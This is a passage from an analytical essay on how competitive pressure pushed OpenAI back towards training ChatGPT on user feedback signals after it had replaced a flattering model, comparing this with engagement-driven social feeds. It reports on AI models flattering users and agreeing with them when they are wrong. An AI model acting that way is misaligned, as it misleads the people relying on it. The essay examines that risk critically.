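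The safer model was less popular. In the same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality. That could be a fair response to people who found GPT-5 cold, but it could also bring back the old problem if the friendlier setting agrees with users when they are wrong.

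In December, after Google released a strong competitor, Altman declared a "code red" and asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to the Journal, he thought OpenAI had dealt with the method's worst effects and could now benefit from it. He may have been right. A thumbs-down often means that an answer was bad, so a signal that does harm at a high weight can still be useful at a lower one.

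This record doesn't fully meet the test for entrenchment. OpenAI accepted some loss of goodwill when it replaced a popular model with one that flattered users less. But competition soon pushed the company back towards the kind of signal that had caused the trouble, as Ichihashi and Kim's model predicts for apps competing for the same hours of users' time.

After the April episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to testers' impressions. As far as outsiders know, feeds never had such a rule, and Zuckerberg's response to the proposal on reshares put engagement first. Outsiders can test a released model for flattery, but they can't see the versions OpenAI rejected, so they don't know whether it has ever blocked one that worried its testers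 but brought more people back.
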